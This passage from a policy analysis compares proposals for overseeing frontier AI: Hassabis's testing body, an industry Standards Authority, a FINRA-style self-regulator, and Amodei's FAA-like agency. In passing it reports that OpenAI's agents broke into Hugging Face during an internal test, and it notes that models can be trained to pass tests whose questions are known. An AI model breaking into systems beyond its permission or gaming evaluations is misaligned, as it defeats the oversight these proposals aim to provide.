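The move from voluntary to compulsory testing is the least certain part of the plan. Hassabis did not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, and a company that disliked them could keep arguing that they were not. The tests would also be weakest during the trial period, because he expected the body to consult the companies on the first tests and only later build secret ones of its own. Developers who know the questions can train their models to answer them, so a good score in the first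 year might mean little.

The design also reviews models rather late, since a review before release would not have covered the internal test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Thomas's July version would test models that a company uses only internally and audit the company's practices from the choice of training data onwards. Hassabis went further than Thomas in suggesting that the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, which would need an antitrust exemption that Congress has not granted.

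### The Standards Authority and the Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's essay. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

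On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had not publicly announced a launch by early December.

The companies had originally wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the most detailed account of The Information's report, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

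This complicates the view that self-governance is always a way of avoiding regulation. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". Three months later it was planning a voluntary body because the government had declined to take part. But the chief executive of another Forum member had helped to block the supervised version. The industry was divided, and the companies that wanted less regulation got their way.

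#### What it would do

The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of that testing, and some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

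Accrediting auditors could be useful soonest, because the six companies in the White House accord must engage outside auditors by the end of December. If the Authority starts in 2027, the companies will have to choose auditors that no one has yet accredited.

The people the group had discussed for the leading posts included Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who defended responsible scaling policies in 2023. Some of them had not yet been approached. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise in testing, but advisers can't block a release unless the Authority's rules let them, and the companies have not said what powers the Authority would have.

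#### Why not use the Forum?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make up half of the Forum's membership, and the Forum's aims overlap heavily with those of the planned Authority. 李 describes the Authority as better able to act than the Forum and directly involved in testing and assessment. Legally, though, it would be much like the Forum, a private body whose rules bind only those who agree to them.

None of the reports explains why the three companies did not strengthen the Forum instead. One plausible reason is that each Forum member appoints a board director, so Meta would have had a say in the new powers. The planners do not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or most developers of freely downloadable models, although their models could qualify later. Microsoft is not among the planners either, even though Nadella praised Hassabis's recommendations. Three of the Forum's six members were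 planning the new institution within months of June, when the Forum's director advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new institutions.

The two bodies could divide the work, with the Forum writing guidance and passing on warnings while the Authority accredits auditors and organises tests. But someone who had taken part in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's missing library of tests gives this view some support.

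### Objections and replies

#### Too few firms to police one another

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so losing one costs it almost nothing. An AI self-regulator might have only a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful. If they paid equal fees, expelling one would cut the regulator's income by a twelfth. The firms would also depend on one another's goodwill, since a company that votes to delay a rival's model may later need that rival's vote for its own.

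Investments further reduce the number of members that are independent of one another. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. On a board with one seat for each of the Forum's six members, Amazon, Anthropic and Google would hold half the votes.

Thomas answered that a small membership also makes supervision easier, because the public and the agency can watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands. He also expected companies to want their rivals scrutinised, since each rule burdens some of them more than others. That holds for many rules, but less so for one that would slow every company down. A stronger safeguard in his plan is that independent governors would outnumber those from the industry. He would also fund the body with a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that it did not depend on fees from the developers it polices. The levy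 would reduce that dependence without removing it, because three of the largest sellers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models.

The nuclear industry's INPO also polices a small group, but with little competition among its members and the NRC behind it.

#### No statute to delegate power

FINRA can bar a firm because Congress gave the SEC power over brokers and allowed it to rely on private bodies. No statute gives anyone that power over AI developers. The president could perhaps have created a voluntary body by executive order, but an order could not have forced a company to join.

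Even with a statute, the private nondelegation doctrine would bar the self-regulator from making or enforcing binding law unless a government agency had the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on this doctrine when it temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the self-regulator might need the agency's agreement before it could shut a developer out of the market, which would slow it down when speed mattered most.

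Thomas accepted that a full SRO requires legislation. He suggested that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust law, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that met the agreement's standards. Losing government contracts would hurt the largest companies, though a developer that sold mainly to consumers could ignore the threat.

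#### Capture

Critics mainly worry that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He asked who would write the guardrails and whose interests they would protect, though he did not object to guardrails themselves. Others in the industry worry that the Authority could keep developers of open models from helping to set the standards.

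Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* made a related criticism of the FARO, that Google would help decide which harms deserve a regulator. Google's plan reserves the special regulator for threats to national security and public safety, and leaves widely used products such as chatbots mostly to existing law, with some amendments. There are sound reasons to treat a pathogen differently from a misleading chatbot, but Google also benefits from this division because it earns most of its money from widely used products.

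Thomas replied that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would replace some of this with a public process in which outsiders can comment. He also thought compliance costs would not keep newcomers out, because anyone building a frontier model already spends billions on computing. This answers the worry about costs better than it answers Gomez's objection, because a rule can favour the companies that wrote it without being expensive to follow, for instance by requiring safeguards that only the seller of a closed model can maintain.

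Thomas's safeguards against capture would give the industry a veto over the independent governors who are supposed to restrain it. He would seat a new independent governor only if a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent governors agreed, so that companies would respect the result. On a board with ten industry governors, as FINRA has, any five of them could block a candidate. The companies would probably use this veto quietly, by keeping severe critics from reaching a vote.

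His answer to a self-regulator that is slow to write rules is more convincing. The supervisor could set it a deadline to write a rule on a given subject, and impose its own rule if the result was inadequate. The companies would then have a reason to write a serious rule, because the supervisor's version might suit them less.

#### FINRA's own record

The FINRA model has had serious failures. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid dealers at least $250 instead of $125. The dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped the practice. The SEC later required self-regulators to include more people from outside the industry on their boards.

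For AI, this is a more worrying precedent than an ordinary fraud, because the rivals shared an interest in the abuse and their own organisation was supposed to police it. It is also a reason to have the independent majority Thomas wants.

Bernie Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, prompted FINRA to create an office for whistleblowers. Thomas argued that a swindler can hide among thousands of brokers but could not hide among a dozen AI companies. Madoff does not fit this argument well, because he was a prominent broker who had been chairman of Nasdaq. The SEC also failed to act on detailed warnings about him, so his case does not support relying on a government agency alone.

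Critics also complain that FINRA is too secretive, that it benefits from the fines it collects, and that the people it investigates lack protections they would have against the government. Thomas thinks a statute could fix all three from the start. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that the advantages outweigh the weaknesses, although the SEC has been part of the system since 1934.

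A deeper difference is timing. FINRA mostly examines what firms have already done, and it can order firms that cheated customers to pay the money back. It does not generally decide whether a new product may go on sale. The AI plans need a body that can stop a release beforehand, because nobody can repay the victims of an engineered pandemic. In that respect, agencies that approve aircraft or medicines are a better comparison.

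### Amodei's case for a government regulator

Amodei has argued for that kind of agency. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would have the power to block model releases from its first day. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. SiliconANGLE dates his essay to about a month before Hassabis's. His November proposals extended the blocking power to training.

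He and Hassabis both want the United States to take the lead, and both would regulate only the most capable models. Hassabis's plan would also, in its later phase, bar the sale of models that fail their tests. They disagree about what should happen before that phase, and about whether the government or an industry-funded body should make the final decision.

An invented example shows why the first point matters. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year, of which one is dangerous. The available tests always catch a dangerous model but wrongly fail one safe model in ten. Amodei's agency would stop the dangerous model and delay about two safe ones. Under a voluntary scheme, the developers of all three models would decide for themselves whether to release them. If the dangerous model could help to cause a pandemic, delaying two safe ones would be worth it. If the tests were much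 worse, or the danger much milder, Hassabis's trial period would make more sense.

Anthropic's conduct supports Amodei's argument, since it dropped its unconditional promise to pause partly because of its rivals. An agency whose rules bound every developer would remove that excuse and could act without the rivals' agreement. Stan reports that Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

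Thomas conceded that Congress could in theory give a government agency all the advantages of an SRO, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He doubted that it would, because it never has and does not usually let civil servants earn $1 million. More money would also only partly remove the limits on government expertise. The FAA, for example, lets aircraft makers' own employees do some of its certification work, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

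Thomas also objects that an agency with the power to block models could use it for political reasons, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would give the governors of an SRO terms of more than four years and let only their own board remove them. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June makes the danger easy to imagine, and Amodei wants a blocking power even though his own company suffered from one. But the Commerce Department was improvising then, without published tests or a clear way to appeal, and a statute could require both.

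The two approaches can also be combined. In Thomas's July design, the self-regulator would carry out examinations and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency kept the power to suspend a model or impose large fines. If Congress also gave the agency the power to block releases from the start, Amodei would get most of what he wants. Unless the agency kept its own testers, it would still depend on the self-regulator's examiners to tell it which models to block.

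Thomas thought an SRO was the easiest form of regulation to pass because opponents of state laws would get one national standard and safety advocates would get enforceable rules. But House Democrats had already rejected a similar compromise in the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Amodei's agency would face the same dispute over state laws, and it would also need support from companies that praised Hassabis's plan partly because it began with their consent.
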